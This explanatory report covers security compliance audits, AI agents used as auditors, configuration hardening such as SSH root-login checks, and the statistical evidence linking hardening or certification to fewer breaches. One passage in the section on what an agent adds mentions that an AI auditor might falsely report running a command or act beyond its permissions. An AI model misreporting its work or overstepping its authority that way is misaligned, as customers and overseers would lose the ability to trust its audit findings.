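# AI agents as security compliance auditors: do their passes mean fewer breaches?

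## What is a security compliance audit, and what do AI agents do in one?

A security compliance audit checks whether an organisation meets a published set of security requirements. Companies that hold other people's data undergo these audits largely because their customers ask for them. A customer cannot inspect a supplier's servers, so it relies on a report or certificate from someone who has. Accountants, consultants and scanning programs have long done this work, and AI auditors now do part of it. An AI auditor is an agent built on a language model that gathers or judges audit evidence, whether or not a person signs the result.

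Customers take a pass as a sign that a breach, an intrusion that exposes or damages data or systems, has become less likely. It was an open question whether they were right even before AI was used in audits. AI auditors add a second question of how far to trust their account of the evidence.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a hospital wants to buy payroll software, and the supplier will hold the bank details of the hospital's staff. The hospital asks for an audit report. The audit starts from a *requirement*, such as restricting administrator access to the supplier's servers. A *control* is a safeguard the supplier says it has in place to meet that requirement. Here, the control is that administrators log in under their own names and nobody logs in remotely as "root", the account with unrestricted access to a Linux machine. A *check* is a pass-or-fail test of one part of that claim, such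 as whether a particular server refuses remote root logins.

The command output that answers the question is *evidence*, as are policies, screenshots, approval tickets and interview notes. The auditor weighs the evidence for all the controls, reaches a *verdict* and writes the *report*. The hospital then decides whether to sign the contract without having seen any of the evidence.

### Benchmarks, frameworks and penetration tests

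A configuration benchmark is a published list of secure settings for one product, such as a version of Windows or a database. It is not a test of AI ability. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, publishes a widely used set called the CIS Benchmarks, which volunteers and vendors write by consensus. CIS says it has more than 100, covering over 25 product families. Hardening means changing a system's settings to match such a baseline.

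Most CIS Benchmarks have more than one profile, and the profiles differ in strictness. Level 1 contains basic recommendations that an organisation can apply fairly quickly without much loss of performance. Level 2 is for environments where security is the top priority, and CIS warns that its settings can harm an organisation if applied carelessly. CIS also advises trying any profile on a test system first.

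The US Department of Defense has its own lists, the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes. Some CIS Benchmarks include a STIG profile for organisations that must follow them. DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025) says each entry must have a requirement containing the word "must", a discussion of the risk, exact steps for the check, and a closing condition of the form "If... this is a finding". Each entry also has a severity category. Exploiting a Category I flaw leads directly and immediately to a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. Exploiting a Category II flaw could lead to such a loss, and a Category III flaw weakens the protection against one. Before publication, a DISA specialist tries the checks on the product to see whether they distinguish compliant systems from non-compliant ones.

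A framework is much wider and sets security requirements for a whole organisation, including its staff and paperwork. It also leaves more to judgement. According to the auditor Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, SOC 2 is the framework that most online software companies and data centres hear about from their customers during a sale. An independent firm of certified public accountants examines the company's controls over security and, if the company wants, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. The firm then issues an examination report, whereas ISO 27001 leads to a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*.

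In a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of time. The difference matters because an upgrade or a hurried repair can undo security settings that were hardened earlier, and a Type I examination would not catch that. Auditors typically issue a Type II report 30 to 45 days after the period ends, according to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), so even a new one describes the recent past.

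KPMG also lists what the audited company's management decides before the auditor starts: which services and systems the examination covers, which of the five categories apply, which type of report to buy, what period to examine and whether to include the company's own suppliers. Management also specifies the commitments that the auditor will judge the controls against. A customer who sees only "SOC 2" on a web page has to open the report to learn any of this.

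Two other international frameworks come up often. Susnjara and Smalley's *What are CIS Benchmarks?* describes ISO 27001 as a risk-based approach to managing sensitive information and PCI DSS as a set of requirements for protecting payment card data.

Britain's Cyber Essentials is smaller and cheaper, and what a certificate means depends on its level and the year it was issued. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire about five controls (firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates), and a qualified assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit of the company's systems. A guide for businesses, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, puts the starting price of the basic level at £320 plus tax, and both certificates last 12 months. The detailed requirements change every year. The version in force since 27 April 2026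 keeps the same five controls but is stricter on cloud services and multi-factor login. The British government's overview page, also titled *Cyber Essentials scheme*, counts 49,248 certificates in twelve months and says companies need a current one to bid on government contracts that involve personal or financial data.

In a penetration test, a tester tries, with permission, to break into a running system. The tester surveys the target, picks tools, reads the results and changes course when an attempt fails. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes the practice in roughly this way. The result is a list of ways into the system. A test that finds nothing shows only that this tester did not get in during the time available, but unlike comparing settings with a list, it does subject the system to something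 like an attack.

### One check from end to end

One rule, for example, forbids logging in as root over SSH, the encrypted protocol administrators use to reach distant machines. Root can read, change or delete anything on a Linux machine. DISA gives two reasons for the rule in its entry for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, *RHEL 10 must not permit direct logins to the root account*. When people use personal accounts, the organisation can tell who did what, and attackers get fewer chances to attack root's password directly. DISA rates a violation Category II.

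The check serves several frameworks. Datadog, a monitoring company, tags its version of the check with requirement numbers from PCI DSS and from catalogues published by NIST, the US standards agency. One line of output, right or wrong, can therefore be used as evidence in several audits.

The setting is one line of text, `PermitRootLogin no`. OpenBSD's *sshd_config* manual for the SSH server lists three alternatives to `no`. The value `yes` lets root log in, `prohibit-password` (the default) blocks passwords but allows other methods such as cryptographic keys, and `forced-commands-only` restricts root to commands an administrator has set in advance.

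The line is easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether it takes effect, because the server uses the first value it reads. On recent Red Hat systems, an instruction near the top of the main settings file loads a directory of smaller files in alphabetical order. A `yes` in one of those files overrides a `no` further down the main file.

Red Hat's *How to disable root log in via ssh in RHEL 9/10* deals with root logins that keep working despite a `no` in the main file. On a forum for AlmaLinux, a related system, a user answering the question *Ssh root login disabled* explained that the installer option "allow root login with password" can cause this by leaving behind a small file that contains `yes`. Red Hat also describes the reverse, where an administrator writes `yes` in the main file but root still cannot log in because CIS hardening has put a `no` in a file that the server reads earlier.

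#### What a scanner reads

A rule-based scanner applies fixed tests to settings like this one. CIS's scanner, CIS-CAT, compares a machine with the matching benchmark and reports the result. A benchmark can hold hundreds of recommendations, and CIS's *How Configuration Assessments Help Improve Cyber Defenses* describes automation as the key to checking them across many machines. A scanner is fast and repeatable, but it can find problems only where its instructions tell it to look.

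Those instructions produce both false passes and false failures. In March 2026, in *ocp4*, the developer sebrandon1 proposed a fix to an open-source library of checks. On Red Hat's OpenShift platform, the scanner read only the main SSH configuration file, so it failed machines that correctly blocked root login in smaller files. Red Hat's *SSH rules are fragile with drop-in configuration files* describes a problem with a check on another SSH setting. The scanner looked in the right directory but could not determine which of two contradictory lines took precedence, and it kept failing a system after the product's own automatic fix had corrected it.

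False failures like these waste engineers' time, but somebody usually investigates them. A false pass is worse because it gives nobody a reason to look. Gabe (2014), a contributor to an earlier version of such a library, posted repairs for three SSH checks, including one for root login, that had reported a pass on systems where nobody had configured the setting.

One remedy is to have the server program report its effective settings instead of interpreting its files. DISA's older entry, *RHEL 9 must not permit direct logons to the root account*, only searches the files and prints every matching line. The RHEL 10 entry adds a second command, `sshd -T`, which makes the program resolve all its files and print the resulting value. Checking the effective setting is good practice, but it doesn't require an AI agent, because a scanner can run the same command. A user reported to Red Hat that a newer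 release of its scanner relies on that output and that three checks now failed although the files looked correct. The user suspected that the change of method was the cause.

The command also leaves some gaps. It reads the files on disk, so a server may still be using an old value if nobody has restarted it since the last edit. `Match` blocks can also override the general setting for particular users or network addresses. For example, an administrator could forbid root logins everywhere and then allow them from the address of one backup server. DISA's file search would print the line that grants the exception. But read literally, its condition for a finding only checks for a `no` in a file that comes early enough, so the system would pass.

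#### What an agent can add

Whether that exception is a flaw depends on facts that are not on the server, such as whether somebody approved it and whether the approval has expired. DISA's guide has a similar example, a test for Bluetooth that does not apply where the organisation needs Bluetooth for "approved external devices". The command can detect the Bluetooth component but not the approval.

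Nie and colleagues define an agent by a loop in which it observes the current state, chooses an action such as running a tool, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing again. On the backup server, an agent might find the `Match` block, search the ticket system for the address, and find a request for an exception. It might then read that the security manager approved the request until 30 June, check the access policy to see whether a security manager may grant such exceptions, and compare the date with today's. A scanner with fixed rules stops after finding the `Match` block. A human auditor could do all of this, but hardly for every setting on every machine.

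Each step also adds a way for the audit to go wrong. The agent may pick up a ticket for a different server with a similar name, treat a request as an approval, overlook a clause in the policy, or write that it ran a command when it did not. A scanner repeats the same mistake on every machine, which makes the mistake findable, while an agent may judge the same file differently on two occasions. These agent errors are expected from the way language models work, whereas the documented errors above all come from rule-based scanners.

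More generally, Nie and colleagues argue that a security agent's success at its final task does not show whether it used the evidence faithfully or stayed within its permissions. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. This gap is a problem in an auditor, and a reason to keep the raw output of every command beside the agent's reading of it, so that a second auditor can repeat the test.

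### Three jobs for an AI agent

"AI in auditing" covers three jobs. An agent can prepare evidence for the audited company, which wants to pass, by collecting settings, matching policies to requirements and drafting answers to the auditor's questions. It can assist a human auditor by reading the audit file, choosing samples and proposing findings that the human accepts or rejects. Or it can reach the verdict itself, so that its pass or fail enters the report without anyone repeating the work.

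It can be hard to tell whether an AI agent is assisting an auditor or making the judgments itself. An accounting firm must issue a SOC 2 report, so the firm is always formally responsible for the conclusions. But if a partner spends one afternoon signing two hundred conclusions that an agent drafted, the agent has effectively made the judgments.

Vendors now sell agents for this work. *Optro Launches Domain-Trained Agents for Audit, Compliance, Third-Party Risk, and AI Governance* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported one such launch in October 2026. Optro advertises its platform as having "human-led control", a phrase that fits preparing and assisting better than judging and doesn't specify how much the human reviews. Audit firms already have close enough business ties with SOC 2 tool providers that the American accountants' institute directs firms to ethics guidance about these arrangements (AICPA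 & CIMA, *System and Organization Controls*).

*If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?* (Kashyap, 2026), an opinion piece from the same month, raises the third job in its title and calls for security governance in place of compliance-driven "security theatre". The product launch and the opinion piece are evidence of a market and of unease about it, but they do not establish how many audits already rest on a verdict that no person has reviewed.

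### How a pass can mislead

*Checkbox assurance* is a favourable audit result that shows the checks were satisfied but gives little evidence about whether attacks would fail. Suppose the payroll supplier has disabled remote root login on every server, but its five administrators share one account called "ops", which has root's powers and a password that any of them could guess. The auditor correctly passes the root-login check. Yet nobody can tell which administrator did what, and an attacker has an easy password to target, which are the two problems DISA's rule was meant to prevent.

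The *miss rate* measures an auditor's mistakes as the share of real flaws it fails to report. If a system has 20 real flaws and the auditor reports 15 of them, the miss rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The total has to include flaws the auditor never noticed, so someone other than the auditor must supply it.

A *false pass* is a favourable verdict on a whole company that has a flaw which should have disqualified it. For example, the framework may require two-factor login for all remote administrators, and the auditor passes a company where one forgotten server lacks it. An auditor with a low miss rate, say one flaw in twenty, can still give a false pass, because the flaw it misses may be a disqualifying one.

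The rate of false passes also depends on whether it is measured against all passes or against the companies that should have failed. Suppose 10 of 100 audited companies have a disqualifying flaw, and the auditor passes all 90 sound companies and 4 of the flawed ones. About 4% of the passes are false (4 of 94), which sounds respectable to a customer choosing among certified suppliers. But the auditor passed 4 of the 10 flawed companies, a 40% failure rate for anyone relying on the audit to stop bad suppliers.

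For the hospital, then, a supplier's pass means safety only if two conditions hold. The checks must track security, so that systems that satisfy them are harder to break into. The auditor must also apply the checks truthfully, so that a pass in the report matches what a second person would find on the server. Breach records from organisations audited by people and scanners are evidence about the first condition, even if AI agents do future audits. But a human auditor's record is no evidence of whether an AI auditor applies the checks truthfully, so that needs a separate test.

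## Do organisations with hardened systems suffer fewer breaches?

Probably somewhat fewer, but the evidence is indirect, and the figure people quote most often, a nearly sixfold difference, rests on a weak comparison.

The ideal study would compare many organisations' scores on the CIS Benchmarks or the STIGs with the number of breaches each one suffered over the next few years. A short search found no such study, though one may exist. The available evidence comes from insurance questionnaires, a government survey and external network scans, none of which involved an AI auditor.

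According to *Cyber Risk Intelligence and Security Posture (CRISP)*, a paper about making STIG results more useful to defenders, a large organisation's assessment often produces more than 300,000 findings per cycle, and security teams struggle to explain what those findings mean for the risk of attack. To learn whether hardened systems suffer fewer breaches, someone would have to match the findings with breach records, which organisations have little reason to publish.

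The Center for Internet Security (CIS) bases the case for its benchmarks on how attackers behave. Its *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites Verizon's yearly breach report, in which 83% of privilege escalation incidents did not involve exploiting a software vulnerability. In privilege escalation, an intruder gains more powers than they started with. CIS concludes that attackers often rely on misconfigurations, excessive permissions and stolen credentials. The finding is a good reason to expect hardening to help, but it doesn't compare breach rates between organisations that apply the benchmarks and those that don't.

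Other researchers have assessed in theory which attacks a set of controls would stop. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies, describes one such exercise on the controls in Britain's Cyber Essentials. The researchers invented four companies and randomly drew 200 real vulnerabilities, of which 137 could have affected at least one company. They judged that the controls would fully or partly deal with 98.5% of those 137. But the exercise assumed that companies install patches promptly, and real attackers do not choose vulnerabilities at random, using only about 5% of known ones.

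Judgements about how effective patching is in real incidents also vary widely. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) rates patching as effective in 19 of 45 incidents (42%), compared with 87.5% in an earlier study.

*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) comes closer to measuring real outcomes by counting incidents at several organisations in the six months before and after they changed their controls. It associates the changes with fewer incidents. However, organisations often tighten security after a run of incidents, and incidents tend to fall after such a run anyway, so the changes may not have caused the decrease.

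### The sixfold difference in insurance claims

The best-known figure comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The company matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire of several hundred questions with their US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both paid claims and notices of events that led to no insured loss.

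For each question they worked out a "signal strength":

signal strength = (share with an event among companies answering no) ÷ (share with an event among companies answering yes)

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had events twice as often. The highest value, 5.58, was for a hardening question about whether the company's configuration tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings to systems". In a press release, Marsh McLennan (2023) said the result showed that companies with automated hardening were nearly six times less likely to have an incident.

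| What the company says it does | Share answering yes | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tools enforce and redeploy configuration settings | 96% | 5.58 |
| Special software manages administrator rights on desktops | 35% | 2.92 |
| Target of 7 days for patching high-severity flaws | 24% | 2.19 |
| Target of 7 days for patching critical flaws | 53% | 1.57 |
| Two-factor login for all remote access | not given | 1.25 |
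| Two-factor login for all administrator accounts | not given | 0.85 |
| Two-factor login for the most sensitive data and systems | not given | 0.84 |

The hardening result depends on the 4% of companies that answered no. Marsh gives neither the number of companies nor a margin of error, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the event rates. About 9.6% of all companies had an event. If that rate applies to the companies that answered this question, then of every 1,000 companies, 960 answered yes and about 78 of them (8%) had an event, while 40 answered no and about 18 of them (45%) did. If five of those 18 had avoided an event, the ratio between the two rates would have been 4. Marsh also picked its top result from a long list of questions, and the largest of many noisy ratios is usually an overestimate.

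A more serious problem is that Marsh tested each control alone, without accounting for what else the company had. By 2021 a company that could not enforce its own settings was unusual, and it probably lacked other things too, such as staff, money or an inventory of its machines. The ratio for hardening therefore includes the effects of all of these. The patching rows suggest that this happens. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so a fast target for patching them should matter more, yet it has the weaker signal. A likely explanation is that only very diligent companies set a seven-day target for high-severity flaws, so the stronger signal reflects their general diligence.

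The two-factor rows support the same conclusion. Taken literally, a value of 0.85 means that companies requiring two-factor login for all administrators had more events than companies that didn't. Marsh reads values below 1 as no discernible effect, which is sensible, since two-factor login is unlikely to cause events. But if chance or differences between companies can push a useful control's value below 1, they can also push another control's value up to 5.58.

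Differences between industries could explain some of this. Education had an event rate of 18.8%, against 8.5% in retail and wholesale trade. Marsh attributes the difference to education's slower adoption of some controls. Hardening cannot be one of those controls, because 95% of educational organisations answered yes to the hardening question, compared with 93% of retailers and wholesalers.

Woods and Seymour warn that tests of one variable at a time can produce spurious findings, but they also say that the size of the hardening result should not be understated. They rank reducing an organisation's "attack surface", the parts of its systems that an attacker can reach, as the most effective measure in the literature, and they count hardening as part of it. The ranking is based partly on Marsh's 5.58, so it is not independent support for that figure. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition,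 a cyber insurer whose data the review uses.

Finally, the question was about enforcement. A company could truthfully answer yes if its tools reapplied weak settings every night, but would have to answer no if it had hardened every server by hand last year. The result fits the idea that settings drift and have to be continually restored, but it gives no estimate of how much a higher benchmark score would reduce breaches.

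### Did hardening drop out of the top four?

Marsh repeated the exercise in 2025 with answers from thousands of organisations, and the news coverage gave the impression that hardening was no longer among the strongest controls. Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security insurance* listed the top four as endpoint detection and response (software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack), logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident planning.

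The list matches Marsh McLennan's press release on Business Wire. The version on the company's website, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), is otherwise almost identical but puts incident planning fifth, behind "network hardening techniques" and the same three controls. A reprint of the release dated 1 September 2025 also has the longer list. The simplest explanation is that the first text left out hardening by mistake and the company then corrected it, although neither version mentions a correction. Hardening therefore most likely stayed in the top four.

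This modestly supports the 2023 result. The release gives no figure for hardening, and "network hardening techniques" may cover different questions from the one that scored 5.58. Computer Weekly also cautions that too much changed between the two years to compare them directly.

The figures that the 2025 release does give are much smaller than those of 2023. Companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious event, or a signal strength of about 1.15. In 2023 even the tenth-ranked question scored 1.56. Marsh may have changed its method, or the gap between companies with and without a control may have narrowed as more of them adopted it. Either way, the sixfold figure may no longer hold.

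Even a real fall in the ranking would not have meant that hardening had stopped working. A question can only distinguish between companies that answer it differently, so a control that works can still fall in the ranking once nearly every company has it. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) makes this point about several controls in the newer data. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of companies with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91%, and two-factor login became nearly universal, so merely having them no longer sets a company apart.

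### What a yes or no leaves out

The more useful findings of 2025 concern how widely companies deploy a control. Marsh McLennan found that each 25% increase in the coverage of laptops and workstations by endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If the steps compound, a breach is about 34% less likely with full coverage than with none (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that companies did better still when they let the software block suspicious activity.

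Marsh's 2023 study lost information because its analysts had to turn every answer into a yes or a no. For one question about managing devices, they counted anything from 75% to 100% as yes. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 laptops, and one runs endpoint detection software on 760 of them while the other runs it on all 1,000. Scored the same way, both would pass, although the first company has 240 laptops on which an intruder could go unnoticed.

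The same pattern holds for multi-factor authentication (MFA). No single question about MFA had a strong signal in 2023, but requiring it for remote access, administrators and sensitive systems together had a signal strength of 1.44. Scott Stransky, who led the research, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies put it on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". In 2025, companies using phishing-resistant MFA had a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than companies using other forms.

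Two-factor login looks far more effective in studies of individual accounts than in Marsh's figures. Woods and Seymour cite research on Microsoft accounts in which it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. They suggest that some of the protection is lost when an organisation rolls it out unevenly, or that Marsh's larger clients face more capable attackers. A company with 99% coverage may still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one account without the second factor.

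Some answers describe intentions, such as a target for patching high-severity flaws. The share of companies with such a target rose from 24% to 89% between 2023 and 2025, according to Computer Weekly. A target is easy to write down, and an auditor who checks only that it exists learns little about when the company installed the patches. Woods and Seymour conclude from the literature as a whole that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. This is a reason for any auditor to report the share of machines covered alongside the pass or fail.

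### Why companies with more controls report more attacks

In many datasets, organisations with more security have *more* incidents. Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this pattern in a survey of Israeli businesses and tried to explain it in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*.

Israel's statistics office and its National Cyber Directorate ran the survey in 2020 and 2021. The law required companies to answer, and 2,020 of 2,500 did. They reported which of 20 controls they used and whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. The researchers analysed the 993 companies that knew of the directorate's published security guidance. On average, these companies had 15 of the 20 controls, and 46% had handled an attack. With company size, industry and internet use held constant, each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage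 point higher chance of having handled an attack.

One reason is reverse causation. A company that suffers an attack in March and buys five new controls in April will appear in a July survey as a well-protected company with an incident. Another reason is that companies which expect attacks protect themselves more. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), a study of 316 questions about hardening on the Stack Exchange forums, found that fear of attacks was one of the motives for asking. Research on American hospitals, reviewed by Gandal and colleagues, shows that timing matters. One study found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security, while another found that hospitals which invested *before* any breach were less likely to have one later.

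#### The instrumental variable

The cleanest solution would be an experiment in which a researcher tosses a coin for each company, gives extra controls to those that get heads, and compares the two groups' incidents a year later. Attacks cannot influence a coin toss, so any difference would have to come from the controls.

An instrumental variable substitutes for random assignment. It has to change how many controls companies have, be unrelated to other causes of incidents, and affect incidents only through the controls. Gandal and colleagues used whether a company said it had fully implemented the directorate's guidance. The directorate issued the guidance in June 2017, and the survey covered incidents from 2019 at the earliest, so companies had time to act on the guidance before those incidents.

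Their summary figures are enough for a simple version of the estimate.

| | Fully implemented | Partly or not at all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 384 | 609 | |
| Handled an incident | 42% | 49% | −7 points |
| Average number of controls | 15.8 | 14.7 | +1.1 |

The companies that followed the guidance had 1.1 more controls and an incident rate 7 percentage points lower. If the controls account for the whole difference, each one lowers the rate by about 6.4 points (7 ÷ 1.1). The study's own estimate, which holds company characteristics constant, is 4.7 points per control.

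The riskiest companies are large, have high revenue, and use e-commerce and cloud services. For them, going from 13 controls to 18 lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, or about 4.7 percentage points per control. In a second calculation, having all six basic controls lowers the estimated chance from 80% to 42%. The six are strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware protection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

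Both results come from the same gap in incidents, so the second does not prove that the six basic controls alone halve the risk. After adjustment, the companies that followed the guidance had about 5.8 points fewer incidents, 1.24 more controls, and a 15.4-point higher chance of having all six basic ones. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives the effect per control, and dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives the 38-point effect of the basic six. The 38 points therefore include everything the other 14 controls contributed. Companies with all six had 18 controls on average and the rest had 13, so the two results largely describe the same companies. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about particular controls.

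The estimates are also imprecise. The conventional 95% range for the basic six runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5, and the range for five extra controls runs from a fall of 51 to a rise of 4. The p-value is 0.09, so if controls had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 9% of the time. The researchers call this significant, but it misses the 5% threshold that many journals use.

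#### Does the instrument behave like a coin toss?

It meets the first condition, since companies that followed the guidance clearly had more controls. The F-statistic, the standard measure of that link, is about 26, above the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10.

The other two conditions are harder to defend. The guidance is more than 140 pages long, and the researchers do not assume that a company answering "fully" carried out every line. They treat the answer as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only by leading companies to adopt controls. But a vigilant company probably does many other things that the 20 yes-or-no questions don't cover. It may put endpoint software on every laptop, remove old accounts promptly, and listen when an employee reports a strange email. If so, the estimated effect of the controls includes the effect of good management.

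The paper's figures illustrate this worry. Among companies with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had followed the guidance handled an incident, against 65% of those that had not. The researchers attribute the gap to timing, because the second group includes companies that bought their controls after an attack. That could well be right, but the gap would also appear if vigilant companies ran the same controls better, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

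Gandal and colleagues acknowledge a different flaw, that some companies may have followed the guidance *because* of an attack. That would make the true benefit larger than their estimate, so they call the estimate conservative. But unmeasured vigilance would make the true benefit smaller, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The survey counted as an incident any attack that a company's security staff had to deal with, including failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm. An 80% chance of an incident therefore implies a much lower chance of a breach. A company with good monitoring may also report more incidents because it notices more attempts. The companies reported their own controls too, and nobody inspected them.

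Even so, the study seriously addresses reverse causation, unlike Marsh's ratios. The direction of its result is believable and explains why a raw comparison can make useful controls look harmful. Woods and Böhme likewise warn in *SoK*, a review of cyber risk research, that simple statistical relationships between security and harm produce spurious results.

### Misconfigurations visible from outside

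Researchers can avoid relying on self-reporting by measuring organisations' systems directly. In an early and influential attempt, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues predicted which organisations would have an incident without asking them anything.

The researchers began with five kinds of misconfiguration that anyone on the internet can detect: two in the servers that translate website names into addresses, faulty announcements of network routes, website certificates that browsers do not trust, and mail servers that forward anybody's messages. Such faults were common at the time. In one scan, only 10.3 million of 21.4 million secure websites presented a trusted certificate. The researchers took these measurements in the first half of 2013 and used incidents from August 2013 onwards, so the incidents could not have caused the misconfigurations. They added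 records of spam, phishing and scanning from each network, for 258 measurements in all, and trained a program on these and more than 1,000 incident reports.

The program flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that had none. But most organisations have no reported incident in a given year. If 100 out of 10,000 report one, the program would flag 90 of them along with 990 others, so only about one in twelve flagged organisations would have had an incident.

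The prediction behind the 90% also used more than settings. It included spam sent from an organisation's network, which may mean an intruder is already inside. Liu and colleagues say the misconfigurations are not necessarily vulnerabilities themselves, and treat them as symptoms of an organisation that lacks the policies and tools to notice such mistakes. Repairing a certificate would remove the symptom but might leave the organisation just as easy to break into.

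Later studies confirmed some link between outside measurements and security incidents. Woods and Seymour cite one in which the number of open ports (numbered entry points for network connections) predicted signs of compromise at Fortune 500 companies. Another linked risky services exposed to the internet with infected machines. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports a 2022 analysis in which Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with its own incident records for 2018 to 2021. Fourteen measures correlated with incidents, including open ports and encryption configuration, and patching speed had the strongest correlation. Bitsight sells these ratings, and its report gives no effect sizes.

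Patching speed is also second in Woods and Seymour's own ranking, and they found it near the top in data from several providers. Unlike most items on a configuration benchmark, it measures what an organisation does over months, so the organisation can't fix it the week before an audit.

One result in their review concerns companies that host websites for others. The number of addresses and domains that a host managed explained 71% of the variation in how often criminals abused its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Abuse of a host's network is not the same as a breach of the host, and a count of abuse grows with the number of sites. But the result shows that size can far outweigh other factors, and Marsh's sixfold figure doesn't adjust for it.

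## Does passing an audit predict fewer breaches?

Organisations with a certificate or a clean audit tend to have fewer breaches, but much of the difference probably comes from which organisations seek certificates. The best evidence that auditing itself prevents breaches concerns the quality of the auditor's work. In every study below, people did the auditing or the organisations assessed themselves, so none of the results is direct evidence about AI auditors.

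In principle, a pass should be a better guide to breach risk than the insurance questionnaires behind Marsh McLennan's sixfold figure, because somebody outside the company has looked at the answers, though how much better depends on how closely they looked.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

The British government's headline evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. In the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then cyber security minister, cited this figure as proof that the scheme works.

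The figure has grown quickly. The *Annual Review 2022* (2022) from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that oversees the scheme, put it at 60% for small and medium-sized companies. The NCSC's review for 2023 gave 80%, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which a research firm produced for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The 92% had appeared by September 2024 in the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme.

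If 50 in every 1,000 uncertified policyholders made a claim each year, these figures would mean 20, then 10, then 4 claims per 1,000 certified ones. None of the statements gives the actual numbers or explains the change. The scheme had the same five controls throughout, although their detailed requirements changed. The certified group may make so few claims that a handful more or fewer changes the percentage a lot.

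The 92% figure comes from a single commercial source, the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* describes a policy that pays up to £25,000 and is for British organisations with a turnover under £20 million that have certified the whole organisation. The figure therefore seems to describe small organisations with a small policy, and it may not hold for a bank or a large software supplier.

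The comparison group is harder to identify. DSIT's evaluation describes the group used for the 80% figure as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The 92% figure probably uses the same comparison with newer insurance claims, but officials who quote it refer only to organisations "without" Cyber Essentials.

The government cannot check the 92% figure against its own records. In December 2025 a member of parliament asked how many organisations had reported cyber incidents in the past year and how many of those had already adopted Cyber Essentials. The minister replied that the government knows which organisations are certified but holds no data on whether they reported an incident, and then cited the 92% (Narayan, 2025, *Cybercrime*). In an older reply, DCMS, then the responsible ministry, said it did not hold the number of insurance payouts either, because the insurance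 is a commercial arrangement between IASME and the certified organisations. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the 92%, but its footnote cites only certificate statistics and the NCSC's website and names no claims dataset.

Also, not every breach leads to an insurance claim, because an organisation has to notice the breach, remember that it has a policy and think a claim is worth the trouble. Certified organisations get the policy free with a certificate they wanted for other reasons, and some may forget they have it. Organisations without a certificate presumably chose and paid for theirs, perhaps because they expected to need it. The certified group could therefore claim less often even if both groups had the same number of breaches.

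### The selection effect

A more basic problem is the selection effect, a difference between groups that arises from who joined them and not from what joining did.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the other 900 are careless and have a 10% chance. Eighty careful companies and 20 careless ones apply for a new certificate that has no effect on security, and they all pass. On average, the 100 certified companies will have 3.6 breaches a year (3.6%) and the 900 others will have 88.4 (9.8%). The certified companies' breach rate is 63% lower only because careful companies were more likely to apply.

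Cyber Essentials also attracts an unusual group of organisations. DSIT's evaluation reports that 31% of large British companies had a certificate, compared with 3.8% of those with 10 to 49 staff and 0.2% of those with fewer than 10. The evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. The holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of ten, compared with 3.7 for the others. About three quarters of the holders had taken further precautions that the scheme doesn't require. Many also thought they would very likely have put the five controls in place without the certificate, though the evaluators suspect some overconfidence.

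Some of the benefit may still be real, since certificate holders said in interviews that the process had shown them weaknesses they hadn't known about. But the survey can't show whether they then had fewer attacks. The evaluators didn't try to measure this, reasoning that attacks may be rare at any one organisation and that victims may not report them. They also considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, which would have removed much of the selection effect, but chose a design they could finish sooner.

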